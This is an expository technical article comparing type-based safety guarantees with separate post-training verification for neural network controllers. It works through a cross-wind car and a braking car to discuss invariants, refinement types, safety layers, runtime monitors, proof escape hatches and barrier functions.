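# Type-based safety guarantees for neural network controllers, compared with separate verification

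## The safety problem and the two ways to solve it

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. A simple example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches a boiler on or off. Engineers call the controlled system, such as a boiler, an aircraft or a car, the plant, and they use the same word for a mathematical model of that system. The controller and the plant form a feedback loop in which the controller measures the plant's state and returns an action, the action changes the state, and the controller then measures again.

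Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as formulas or short programs. Some newer controllers contain a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts automatically. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, mention cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots as applications. They explain that networks are appealing because they can learn a complicated control strategy and still run fast enough to work in real time. However, nobody can check such a controller by reading it. An engineer can reason about a hand-written program one part at a time because its parts stand for things such as a distance or a braking force, whereas a network's weights have no such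 meanings.

A machine with a neural network in its control loop therefore needs a different kind of safety argument. Engineers can restrict what the controller can output, or leave the output unrestricted and prove after training that the network is safe. In both cases, "controller" means the whole function from measured state to action, and the network may be only one part of it.

### A car in a cross-wind

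*The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) poses the small problem of keeping a vehicle on a straight course while the wind pushes it sideways. Its controller is a few lines of ordinary code. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) replaces that code with a neural network and makes the sensor unreliable. Vehicle is also the name of their language for specifying what a network must do.

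The road is straight and 6 units wide. Four numbers describe the state: the wind speed w, the car's sideways position p (zero is the centre line), the car's own sideways velocity v, and the latest sensor reading m. At each time step the wind speed shifts by some amount d, at most 1 in either direction, and the sensor errs by some amount e, at most 0.25. The new state, marked with a dash, follows from the old one:

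```
w′ = w + d
p′ = p + v + w′
m′ = p′ + e
v′ = v + controller(m′, m)
```

All four numbers start at zero. The car is safe if p stays between −3 and 3 at every step, for any sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors within the limits. There is no last step, so verification researchers call this an infinite time-horizon guarantee.

The network receives only the current and previous sensor readings, with no direct measurement of the wind or the car's true position. It returns one number, a change in sideways velocity. Two readings are just about enough, because the difference between them gives a rough estimate of how fast wind and steering together are moving the car sideways.

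A controller that always returns 0 can let the car drift well into the field within three steps. If the wind strengthens by 1 at every step, the car is at position 1 after the first step, 3 after the second and 6 after the third. Suppose instead that the sensor reads 1.25 after the first step (true position 1, error 0.25) and the controller returns −2.5. If the wind then strengthens by 1 again, to 2, the car moves to 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5.

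The cross-wind car is a toy example, as Daggitt and colleagues concede, but it is simple enough that one can do the sums by hand. In an earlier paper on the same tool, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) steered the car with a network of over 20,000 nodes and called that size "complete overkill" for the task. The same type of result carries over to richer models. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modelled a highway car with a neural network controller and proved that it never collides with its neighbours on a trip of any length, even when reaction time and brake force vary along the way.

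### Why testing is not enough, and what an invariant adds

The obvious way to check a controller is to run it in a simulator many times. In the 1990 version of the problem, all quantities are whole numbers, so at each step the wind can fall by one, stay the same or rise by one. That gives about 3.5 billion possible wind histories over 20 steps and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ over 100. In the version with the network, the wind can shift by any fraction between −1 and 1, so there are infinitely many possibilities from the first step.

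Testing catches crude faults. Imandra, a company that makes a theorem prover of the same name, shows a deliberately broken controller for the 1990 car that fails when the wind rises three times in a row. One random history in 27 begins that way, so random testing would find the fault quickly. A fault that needs 30 particular shifts in a row would appear in about one random history in 200 trillion.

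A tester can hope that a hand-written controller will behave similarly on similar inputs, but has less reason to hope this of a neural network. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the well-known finding that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can flip a network's classification of it. Passing a test on one input is therefore weak evidence of how a network will behave on similar inputs.

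Safety can be proved by checking single steps instead of following whole histories. The proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves if it starts there and takes only permitted actions. In Imandra's proof for the 1990 car, the invariant consists of only thirteen combinations of position and total drift, which is wind speed plus the car's own velocity. From each of the thirteen, the controller brings the car back to one of the thirteen, whichever of its three moves the wind makes. These 39 cases cover histories of every length, because the car starts in the set and each step keeps it there.

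An invariant has to exclude states that are harmless in themselves but from which failure is already unavoidable, so it may leave out some states where the car is still on the road. Imandra's set includes position 3 with drift −1, because the car is at the edge but heading back. It excludes position 3 with drift +1, because if the wind holds steady, the car will be at 4, past the edge, one step later.

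Write Inv for the invariant and Safe(s) for the actions permitted in state s, meaning those that keep the next state inside Inv. For the car with the network, Daggitt and colleagues derived a condition on the controller that does this job. Call the current reading x, the previous one y and the controller's output u. Whenever x and y both lie within 3.25 of the centre line (3 for the half-width of the road, 0.25 for the sensor), the output must satisfy

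```
−1.25 < u + 2x − y < 1.25
```

In other words, u must lie in an interval of width 2.5 centred on y − 2x. For the earlier readings, x = 1.25 and y = 0, the permitted outputs run from −3.75 to −1.25. The output −2.5 is in the middle of this interval, and doing nothing (u = 0) is outside it. A short proof by induction shows that outputs in this interval keep the car on the road.

### Types and proof obligations

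A type is a declared set of values. If a programmer declares that a function returns a whole number, a program called a typechecker can check the code before it runs and reject it if it would return text instead. Rushby and Owre (1998), in *Subtypes for Specifications*, describe the general purpose of typechecking as ensuring "the absence of certain undesirable behaviors". In everyday programming these behaviours are fairly mundane, but a programmer could in principle declare a type that excludes steering a car off a road.

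Doing so takes a finer kind of type than "whole number". A refinement type is an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition. The standard illustrations are modest: *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) uses the positive floating-point numbers, { w : float | w > 0 }. Several working languages support refinement types, among them Liquid Haskell, F* and Dafny, according to Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026), in *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*. A dependent type is a type that varies with a value, such as "a list of length n", which is a different type for each n. The permitted actions of the car need both features:

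```
Safe(x, y) = { u : real | −1.25 < u + 2x − y < 1.25 }
```

Safe(x, y) contains only the real numbers that satisfy the condition, and because the condition includes x and y, the type depends on the readings. A controller with this output type returns a member of Safe(x, y) whenever the readings x and y are within their limits.

A typechecker accepts the declaration only with a proof that the function returns such values. The statement to be proved is called a proof obligation. Rushby (1997) gives a small example from PVS, a specification language with a theorem prover. If someone declares a constant of type "natural number", PVS generates the obligation to show that at least one natural number exists, because a constant of an empty type would make the whole specification contradictory. A specification does not count as typechecked until someone has proved all its obligations. It is obvious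 that natural numbers exist, but whether any safe actions exist is a real question. Who proves such obligations, and how, depends on the language.

### The two approaches on the car

In the type-based approach, the designer declares that the controller returns a member of Safe(x, y) and builds it so that it cannot return anything else. The network inside the controller may output any number, but a fixed piece of code between the network and the steering always returns a permitted one. For example, when the readings are 1.25 and 0, the permitted interval is −3.75 to −1.25. If the network outputs 0, the fixed code sends a value such as −1.3 to the steering instead. The designer proves once that the fixed code always returns a permitted value, and doesn't need to prove anything about the network's weights.

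In separate verification, the network's output goes to the steering unchanged, and its type is "real number". The designer first trains the network, then runs a neural network verifier, a program that searches for a pair of readings within the limits for which the output breaks the inequality. If the verifier finds such a pair, the designer has to train the network again. Otherwise, it shows that no such pair exists. Daggitt and colleagues did this for the car with a verifier called Marabou. Training alone would not have been enough, since the inequality covers every possible pair of readings and a training set contains finitely many. Cordeiro and colleagues make the same point about networks in general.

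The two approaches use the same inequality and are less distinct than their names suggest. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a verified property of a network, such as its stability under small changes of input, can be read as a refinement type on its inputs and outputs. The practical difference is that an output type enforced by fixed code still holds after the network is retrained, whereas a verifier's result holds only for one particular set of weights. Vehicle therefore records a fingerprint of the network file, so that the proof fails if somebody changes the file afterwards.

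### From "every action is permitted" to "the machine is safe"

Neither approach proves directly that the car is safe. Staying on the road is a property of the car, the wind and the road over time, and Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial chapter on the tool, stresses that the network on its own does not have it. To get there from a fact about the controller's outputs takes an argument, and for the type-based approach the argument has five premises:

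1. Every action that the controller emits in state s is in Safe(s).
2. Actions in Safe(s) keep the state inside Inv.
3. Safe(s) is never empty while the state is inside Inv.
4. The running system matches the formal one.
5. Inv excludes the harms that matter.

Therefore the system is safe.

If the system starts inside Inv, premises 1 and 2 give the step-by-step reasoning of the 39 cases, in which each permitted action keeps the state inside Inv and the next action is also permitted. Premise 3 ensures that there is always a next action to take. It holds for the car as modelled because the interval of permitted outputs always has width 2.5 and the model sets no limit on how sharply the car can change its sideways velocity. With a current reading of 3 and a previous reading of 0, the permitted outputs run from −7.25 to −4.75. If the steering could change the velocity by at most 4 per step, no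 permitted action would exist for those readings, and no fixed code could supply one. The designer would have to find a smaller invariant.

An output type delivers premise 1 and, if someone has proved its obligations properly, premise 3. It does nothing for the rest. Separate verification is in much the same position, which one can see from the form that Daggitt and colleagues (2026) give to their proofs. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the model of the world. Let Φ be the safety of the whole system and ψ the condition on the controller, here the inequality. The proof then has two halves:

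```
ψ(N)    and    for every f:  ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))
```

The verifier checks the left half, which is premise 1 for this one network. The right half is premise 2, that any controller satisfying the inequality keeps the car on the road. This has to be proved by other means, and the type-based approach needs the same proof. Premise 3 needs no separate proof, because if the network provably returns a permitted action for every pair of readings, then a permitted action exists for every pair. Some tools analyse the network and plant together and combine premises 1 and 2 in a single computation, though usually for a limited number of time steps.

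Both approaches depend on premises 4 and 5, which no proof about W, S and N can establish. The car's guarantee assumes a sensor error of at most 0.25. If rain on the lens pushes the error to 0.4, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to this car. Daggitt and colleagues also model time in discrete steps for simplicity, but a real car keeps moving between steps.

As for premise 5, the guarantee covers only one harm, leaving the road. It doesn't limit sideways speed or account for pedestrians or other traffic. It also treats the car as a point. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) formally defines being on the road as having a position within 3 units of the centre line, so a car whose midpoint is exactly 3 units away meets the definition with half its body over the verge.

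## What an output type asserts and who proves it

Written out in full, the type of a safe controller attaches a proof to every action:

```
controller : (s : State) → (s ∈ Inv) → Σ (a : Action). (a ∈ Safe(s))
```

The colon means "has the type", and each arrow separates an input from what follows it. The controller takes a state s and a proof that s is inside the invariant, and returns an action a paired with a proof that a is permitted in s. The symbol Σ (sigma) marks a dependent pair, in which the type of the second element depends on the value of the first.

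Languages with dependent types treat a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type, so a function can take or return a proof like any other value. A false statement is a type with no values. The manual of Idris, one such language, uses a function that joins two lists to show how much a type can express. If the lists have lengths n and m, the function's type requires the result to have length n + m, so a version that loses an item doesn't typecheck.

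For the cross-wind car with readings of 1.25 and 0, the controller can return −2.5 paired with a proof that −1.25 < −2.5 + 2.5 − 0 < 1.25. It can't return 0, because the proof would have to show that 2.5 is less than 1.25.

The controller takes a proof of s ∈ Inv as input because Safe(s) may be empty outside the invariant. The calling code must supply this proof. For the first step, it must show that the starting state is in Inv. After that, the proof that each action is permitted, combined with the theorem that permitted actions keep the state inside Inv, gives the proof for the next step.

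A refinement type expresses the same condition without the pair. The controller returns a plain number, and the typechecker works out what must be true of that number and passes this condition to an automatic solver. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues (2024) explain in *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types (Extended)* that refinement types can express less than full dependent types, but a solver can always decide their conditions if the programmer uses only certain kinds of logic and arithmetic.

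### Types that track only shapes or units

Many typed neural networks have no safety condition in their types, and much of the work in this area concerns the shape of data instead. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions, and its shape is its size along each of them. *TensorType* (Gavranović, 2026) describes a library for Idris 2 that checks tensor operations before the program runs. The library rejects code that reads an entry the tensor doesn't have or rearranges a tensor into an impossible shape, and it extends these checks to data arranged as trees. *Correct by Construction Machine Learning* (Šinkarovs) reports a small image-processing network with similar checks, written in Agda, another dependently typed language. The code generated from it ran about as fast as TensorFlow or PyTorch, the standard tools, so shape checking need not slow a network down.

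These checks rule out mismatched connections between components. For the car, a shape type would reject a network that expects three readings when the car supplies two. It would accept both −2.5 and 0 as outputs, because each is a single number.

Types can also track physical units. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes a compiler design that accepts F − m·a, a force minus a mass times an acceleration, but rejects the same expression with velocity in place of acceleration. The car's equations would fail such a check because the line p′ = p + v + w′ adds speeds to a position, which is correct only if each time step lasts exactly one unit of time. If an engineer ran the controller twice as often, the u in the safety inequality would have to become u/2, since each change of speed would have half as long to act. A unit checker would force the designer to write the time step into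 the equation, which would make this change much harder to miss.

A sideways velocity of 250 metres per second has the same unit as one of 2.5, so checking units does not limit size. Haynes leaves those limits to an analysis outside the type system. A type excludes an unsafe action only if it contains the safety inequality itself or something that implies it.

### Checking a hand-written controller

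Declaring a type does not prove that it holds. Haynes makes a similar point about compilers, which may record an obligation that nobody has discharged. For ordinary control code, though, the proof can be almost automatic, as Chen and colleagues show with MARVeLus, a refinement-typed language for robot programs.

MARVeLus uses Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether any values can make a formula of logic and arithmetic true. The typechecker negates the condition in the type and uses Z3 to search for values that satisfy the negation. The programmer sees any such values as a counterexample. If Z3 proves that none exist, the code has its type.

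One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a tank that must always hold between 1 and 19 litres. It drains at 0.1 litres per second, and a valve adds 0.5 litres per second when open. The controller opens the valve at 1.5 litres and closes it at 18.5. This controller is safe, but a type that only requires a level between 1 and 19 fails the check. Z3 finds the case where the level is exactly 19 and the valve is open, so the level passes the limit before the valve can close. The system never reaches that state, but the type allows it. The programmer has to add that the level is at most 18.96 when the valve is open and at least 1.01 when it is closed, which leaves one time step of 0.1 seconds to react. MARVeLus doesn't find such conditions itself, and Chen and colleagues admit that finding them can take significant effort.

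Their main example is a robot that follows another along a track. The follower brakes as hard as it can whenever its projected stopping point comes too close to the leader's, and otherwise accelerates. The type specifies that the follower always stays behind the leader. The program has 89 lines, 37 of them type specifications, and checking it took less than 1.3 seconds on a 2019 laptop. The proof's model contains only one manoeuvre, in which the leader coasts and then brakes to a standstill while the follower is accelerating. Chen and colleagues argue that this is the worst case, but Z3 did not check that argument.

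They then ran the program on two M-Bot Minis, small wheeled robots used for teaching, on an 8-metre track. They did ten trials with a leader that braked to a stop, ten with one that slowed down and ten with one that never moved. The follower kept clear of the leader, and the smallest final gap was 0.28 metres. That is less than the half-metre safety margin that the code includes and the theorem doesn't require. The robots may have used up some of that margin, although their length could also explain part of the difference.

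The experiment is good evidence that a safety type can cover code that drives a real machine, but it did not involve a neural network. The follower's controller is a single if-then-else, which Z3 can examine in full.

### Three ways to prove it for a network

A designer can try to prove that a trained network has the same kind of type. For the car, the claim would be that the network N, with its current weights, maps every pair of readings within 3.25 of the centre line to a member of Safe(x, y). This is separate verification stated as a type. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) point out in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* that existing network verification projects in effect already work this way.

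The obvious plan is to hand the network to Z3, just as MARVeLus does with its controllers. Komendantskaya and colleagues explain why this fails, using a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, a middle layer of 128 nodes and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Every connection has a weight and every node after the inputs has an offset, so the number of constants is

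```
784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770
```

Each input influences all 128 middle nodes, and each of those influences all 10 outputs, so if the network is written out as a formula, the formula contains every input at least 1,280 times. Each middle node also applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a solver has to consider two cases per node. The 128 nodes give up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸, compared with two for the robot follower.

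Komendantskaya and colleagues conclude that this query would overwhelm any SMT solver, though they don't report trying it. The network is tiny by machine learning standards. Other networks use smoother functions than ReLU, built from exponentials, which Z3 can't handle. MetiTarski was the only solver they knew of that could, but according to its documentation there is "very little hope" of a proof beyond four or five variables. These limits apply to general-purpose solvers. Dedicated network verifiers such as Marabou get much further by exploiting the regular structure of networks, and the car's network has only two inputs.

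The fixed code between network and steering, or safety layer, avoids any reasoning about the weights. For the car, it could turn the network's output n into a permitted action like this:

```
c = y − 2x
steer(n) = c − 1.2    if n < c − 1.2
           c + 1.2    if n > c + 1.2
           n          otherwise
```

In all three cases the result is within 1.2 of c, so it satisfies the inequality, which requires a difference of less than 1.25. This completes the proof, which uses no facts about the network. The proof guarantees safety only if steer is a total function, one that returns a result for every input. In a language that allows endless loops, a function that never finishes can have any type, since it never returns a value that could violate it, so steer could pass the type checker and still leave the car unsafe because its controller had stopped responding.

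A monitor with a fallback controller works differently. It tests the network's action while the car is driving:

```
steer(n) = n          if −1.25 < n + 2x − y < 1.25
           y − 2x     otherwise
```

The typechecker can accept the first line because the code reaches it only if the test has succeeded, which proves what the type requires. Under MARVeLus's typing rule for if-then-else, each branch needs to satisfy the type only when its own condition holds. The second line needs a proof that the fallback is safe. That proof is easy here because y − 2x is the centre of the permitted interval, but it is harder in general. Chen and colleagues point out that VeriPhy, an earlier tool that generates monitors from verified models, assumes that a safe fallback exists.

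If the network outputs 0 when the readings are 1.25 and 0, a verifier reports a counterexample, the safety layer sends −1.3 to the steering, and the monitor sends −2.5. Controllers built in any of these ways can have the same output type, so you can't tell from the type alone what evidence supports it. Choosing between "types" and "verification" means choosing whether to do the proof on the weights after training, on a few lines of fixed code beforehand, or partly at run time, one action at a time.

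Šinkarovs makes a related distinction between "extrinsic" proofs, which are outside the program, and "intrinsic" ones, which are part of it. He objects to extrinsic proofs because anyone can run the program when the proof is incomplete or missing. An intrinsic proof can't be separated from its program in this way, but the programmer has to rewrite the application inside a theorem prover, supply all the proofs, and then find a way to run the result efficiently. A safety layer keeps this work small because only the layer needs rewriting.

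### Training a network to produce the pair

Komendantskaya and colleagues observe that many different networks usually do a job about equally well, so a designer who can't prove one network correct can look for another function of the same type and prove that one correct instead.

Bruno Gavranović has proposed building the type into training itself. In a post on 20 April, he asked how a network could learn to output dependent pairs that are "correct-by-construction" (bgavran, 2026), meaning that the way the network is built guarantees their type. A controller built this way would produce only permitted actions from the start of training. His essay on the question, *Types and Neural Networks*, is mainly about networks that write programs.

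A summary of the essay on the Japanese technology site TechFeed describes the method for a type with two alternatives, say a character or a number. The network has three learned parts. One assigns a probability to each alternative, another produces a character, and the third produces a number. The system picks an alternative according to the probabilities and returns the value from the matching part. The output has the right type whatever the weights are, and training can improve both the choice of alternative and the value. The usual method instead adds a filter after training to block outputs of the wrong type. The filter doesn't change the probabilities the network learned, so the system may return an option with a very low probability, which has the right type but makes no sense.

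The essay's evidence for building structure into training comes from chess. According to the summary, the language model GPT-4 plays at an intermediate level and makes an illegal move in 30% of its games. AlphaZero, a program that uses the rules of chess during training, never makes an illegal move and plays at a superhuman level with far fewer parameters. A reader of Gavranović's post noted that the essay's figures imply a parameter ratio of about 30,000, not the 30 it gives. With either ratio, this is weak evidence for the method, because AlphaZero also trained only on board games and searches ahead before it moves, so the difference in strength has several possible causes. Chess is still a helpful comparison because the legal moves vary with the position just as Safe(s) varies with the state, and a player who makes only legal moves may still play terribly.

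It is less clear how the method would handle an inequality. A network can learn to choose between two alternatives, but it can't be trusted to write a valid proof that −1.25 < u + 2x − y < 1.25. The designer can instead make every possible output a permitted one. For instance, the network could produce any number r, and fixed code could return y − 2x + 1.2·tanh(r), where tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. This formula is smooth, so training can adjust the weights through it. For the car, then, an answer to Gavranović's question is a safety layer that is in place during training.

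### Escape hatches

All of this assumes that the typechecker has checked a proof. Practical languages also let programmers assert properties without proving them, mostly for good reasons, and any feature that allows this can give an unsafe controller a safe type.

The most direct way to bypass a proof is a postulate, a statement that the typechecker accepts as true without proof. Agda has a keyword for postulates, and Lean has "sorry", which stands in for an unfinished proof. A single postulate that all actions are in Safe(s) would make any controller typecheck. A false postulate also makes other proofs in the program unreliable, because a programmer can prove anything from a false statement.

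A cast makes the typechecker treat a value of one type as a value of another. Idris has a function for this called "believe_me". The MARVeLus keyword "models" is similar. It joins a formula for simulation to a reading from a real sensor. In the tank program, the formula computes the next level from the flow, and the sensor measures it. The typechecker checks only the formula and gives the sensor reading the same type. Chen and colleagues leave the designer to ensure that the formula and the sensor agree, which is reasonable because a compiler cannot determine what a sensor will report.

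MARVeLus also treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with this value is false. If the network outputs it, the safety layer above reaches its last line and passes the value on to the steering, even though the proof about real numbers is correct. The monitor happens to be safe here, because its test fails and the fallback takes over.

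Erasure, the deletion of proofs before a program runs, is less of a loophole than the others but makes them harder to notice. Compilers usually erase proofs because they take up space and don't affect the result, so the pair of −2.5 and its proof becomes just −2.5. This is harmless if the typechecker has checked everything, but networks typically run in separate software, often written in Python. If a programmer declares that the Python function returns a member of Safe(x, y), the compiler accepts the declaration without checking it. When the network outputs 0, the running program has no proof to inspect and sends 0 to the steering. It is safer to declare that the function returns an arbitrary floating-point number and to put a safety layer or monitor behind it.

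The typechecker can also be wrong, and a soundness bug in it can let a false statement pass as proved. *Lean4Lean*, a project to verify Lean's typechecker, reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the core of Lean 3 during its entire release history. Some appeared in Lean 4 after its developers extended the core with new features for speed.

Some of these gaps are easy to audit. Agda has a "safe" mode that rejects postulates, and Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, including any leftover "sorry". Neither check covers the Python code or the sensor, so an engineer reviewing a controller with a safe output type has to inspect both by hand.

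## Which invariant the type must contain

The machine can still crash if the type contains the wrong condition, even when nobody has used an escape hatch and every action the controller returns provably has its type. Premise 2 requires permitted actions to keep the state inside the invariant, and premise 3 requires every state in the invariant to have at least one permitted action. A type can easily satisfy one of these premises but not the other.

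### A type that permits a certain crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. An obvious safety type would contain every action that causes no collision before the next decision, where a collision means reaching the obstacle while still moving.

At speed v and maximum braking B, a car needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, which is 400/10 = 40 metres here. If the car is 30 metres from the obstacle, it covers about 2 metres before the next decision, so every action has the safety type, including accelerating. But even if the car brakes as hard as it can from this moment, it hits the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s.

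The invariant behind this type is "no collision so far", and premise 2 holds by definition. Premise 3 fails one step before impact, when the car, under full braking, is about a metre away, still doing 10.5 m/s, and has no permitted action left. A typechecker that requires an action for every state in the invariant would expose the mistake at design time, because no code can supply one for that state, whereas a run-time test of each action would expose it a tenth of a second before the crash.

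Whether a type that covers only the next step is enough depends on the plant. In the introductory example of Prebet and colleagues, the car has to stay at a positive position, and the controller sets its velocity directly, with immediate effect. The controller can always set the velocity to zero, so covering one step is enough. For real cars, the type also has to account for momentum.

### The braking condition

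The controller can't change its mind during a step, so the type must ask whether the car could still stop at the end of the step. Let T be the time between decisions and A the acceleration during the step. The car travels vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) metres to stop. The action is therefore safe if

```
gap ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)
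```

With T = 0.1 seconds and v = 20 m/s, coasting (A = 0) requires a gap of 2 + 0 + 40 = 42 metres. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 2 + 0.01 + 40.80, or about 42.8 metres. At a gap of 41 metres, the car must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder.

For full braking, A is −B and the right-hand side simplifies to v²/(2B), the ordinary stopping distance. So full braking is permitted exactly when the gap is at least the stopping distance, and this gives the invariant:

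```
Inv = { (gap, v) : gap ≥ v²/(2B) }
```

Full braking also keeps this condition true. From a gap of 40 metres at 20 m/s, one step of full braking takes the car 1.975 metres closer and slows it to 19.5 m/s. The gap and the stopping distance are then both 38.025 metres. They shrink by the same amount at every step until the car is at rest. Below 0.5 m/s the car stops before the step ends, so the type needs a separate line for that case, but the car still stops in time. Safe(s) is therefore never empty inside the invariant. The car can't hit anything in the middle of a step either, because it never reverses, so the gap is smallest at the end of the step.

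This invariant is also as large as possible. When less than the stopping distance is left, no sequence of actions avoids the crash, so the type forbids only actions that make a crash unavoidable.

The condition is easier to get wrong when the obstacle is moving, because comparing where two cars would stop isn't always enough to rule out a collision. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², so it needs 20 metres to stop. The front car is one metre ahead, travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², so it needs 25 metres. The rear car's stopping point is 6 metres behind the front car's, yet they collide after about a tenth of a second because the rear car is still much faster. Avoiding the collision would have required an initial gap of 6.25 metres.

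### Proving the cross-wind car's invariant

The invariant for the cross-wind car must constrain more than position, because a car near the edge may already be heading off the road. One can reconstruct a proof by induction from the Agda definitions of Daggitt and colleagues.

The useful quantity is q = p + v + w, the place where the car will be after the next step if the wind holds steady. The invariant has three parts:

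```
|p| < 3      |q| < 2      |m − p| ≤ 0.25
```

All of them hold at the start, when every number is zero. Suppose they hold now, and the wind shifts by d. The new position is p′ = q + d, which is less than 2 + 1 = 3 from the centre line, so the car is still on the road. The old and new sensor readings are both within 3.25 of the centre line, so the controller's inequality applies to them.

It remains to show that the new q is also within 2. The new velocity is v + u, where u is the controller's output, and the equation for the position gives v + w′ = p′ − p. Therefore

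```
q′ = p′ + (v + u) + w′ = u + 2p′ − p
```

This is almost the expression in the controller's inequality, except that it contains true positions where the inequality has readings. The current reading x is p′ plus an error e′, and the previous reading y is p plus an error e. Substituting these gives

```
q′ = (u + 2x − y) − 2e′ + e
```

The inequality bounds the bracket's absolute value by 1.25. The errors add at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, because the current one counts twice and the previous one once. So |q′| is below 2, and the invariant holds again. In the example from the first section, the readings were 1.25 and 0, the output was −2.5, and the true position was 1. This gives q′ = −2.5 + 2 − 0 = −0.5, so the car is somewhere between −1.5 and 0.5 after the next wind shift.

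The proof allots 1 unit of the road's half-width to the wind, 0.75 to the sensor and 1.25 to the controller. All it assumes about the controller is the inequality, so the Agda file that Vehicle exports can omit the network's definition and state only its limits, as the exact fractions 13/4 and 5/4.

The invariant limits q, but not the wind speed or the car's velocity separately. After 100 steps of rising wind, the wind speed is 100 and the car is steering against it at a velocity of about −100. Daggitt and colleagues let both grow without limit for simplicity, so premise 3 depends on unlimited velocity as well as unlimited steering.

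### Control invariance

The same bound of 2 appears in Imandra's proof for the 1990 car. The proof lists thirteen states, and in each of them position plus drift is between −2 and 2. Some states within this bound are not on the list, such as position 1 with drift 1. If the wind rises there, the car moves to position 3 and its drift grows to 2. The 1990 controller receives only which side of the centre line the car was on at the last two readings, and when both were on the positive side it changes the velocity by just −1. This reduces the drift only to 1, and in a steady wind the car leaves the road. A controller that measured the actual distance could have changed the velocity by −3 and ended up at position 3 with drift −1, which is on the list.

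The thirteen states are thus an invariant for one particular controller. A safety type needs a set that works for a controller nobody has trained yet. Control engineers call a set control invariant if every state in it has some action that keeps the next state in the set:

```
for every s in Inv, there is an action a such that
for every disturbance d, next(s, a, d) is in Inv
```

The order matters because the controller has to choose its action without information about what the wind will do. If Safe(s) contains exactly the actions that work for every disturbance, control invariance is the same statement as premise 3. A total function with the controller type from the previous section is itself a proof that Inv is control invariant.

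A set that is invariant under one controller is also control invariant, because that controller's action is always available. The converse is false, as the example of position 1 with drift 1 shows. The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, so every plant has a largest such set. Designers want to find this set because it leaves the network the most freedom.

### Barrier functions

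A plant that moves continuously has no "next state", and engineers often describe its invariant with a function instead. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, define a strict barrier certificate as a smooth function h of the state that meets three conditions:

```
h(s) ≤ 0     for every starting state
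h(s) > 0     for every unsafe state
dh/dt < 0    wherever h(s) = 0
```

For the system to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, h would have to rise through zero. But h is falling wherever it is zero, so the system can never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

For the braking car, an obvious candidate is h = v²/(2B) − gap, the stopping distance minus the distance left. With acceleration a, h changes at the rate v(1 + a/B). If the car coasts at 20 m/s, h rises by 20 metres per second, and if the car brakes fully, h stays constant. Because h does not fall even under full braking, it fails the third condition, although the car is safe. No other function could pass either, because any function of the car's state stays constant while the car is at rest in front of the obstacle. A different version of the condition allows h to stay constant but does not allow it to rise in any state,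 and the fully braking car meets this version. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, mention several such formulations in the literature and choose the strict one.

A control barrier function is the counterpart of a control invariant set, and requires each state to have some available action that satisfies a condition on h. The usual condition is dh/dt ≤ −αh, where α is a positive constant that the designer picks. It lets h rise while the system is well inside the safe set, but more slowly the closer it gets to the boundary. The designer gives up some freedom in exchange for smoother braking. With α = 1 per second, the car at 20 m/s and a gap of 50 metres would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, whereas the exact type would let it accelerate.

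### How designers find an invariant

The invariants so far were derived by hand. This works when the designer understands the physics, and a failed proof often suggests the missing condition, as it did when the cross-wind car's position alone was not enough. Daggitt and colleagues expect that finding the right condition on the controller will usually require "deep expertise in the problem domain" but will not require new methods.

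A computer can instead start with all states that are harmless now and repeatedly delete those from which no action keeps the system in the remaining set. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the first round deletes gaps of up to 1.975 metres, the distance that a fully braking car covers in one step. After 20 rounds, the computer has deleted all gaps up to 30 metres, including that of the car from the beginning of this section. After 40 rounds it has reached 40 metres, and further rounds delete nothing at that speed.

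The problem is the number of states. If the computer divides each quantity into 100 steps, the braking car's two quantities give 10,000 cells. A drone has about twelve quantities, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, which give 10²⁴ cells. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would take about 30 million years to complete one round.

Reachability tools avoid the grid. They work forwards from the starting states and compute a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If the shape stops growing, it is an invariant. But the shape also includes states that the system can't reach, and these extra states can add up quickly. In the cross-wind example, after one step the car's position is within 1 of the centre line and, with a permitted output, its velocity is between −3.75 and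 3.75. A tool that stores only these ranges must allow for a car on the right that is also steering hard to the right. Since the wind speed can be 2 by then, its bound on the position after the second step is 1 + 3.75 + 2 = 6.75, which is far off the road, although the car never leaves it. No box could capture this invariant anyway, because the invariant limits only the sum q, not the wind or velocity separately.

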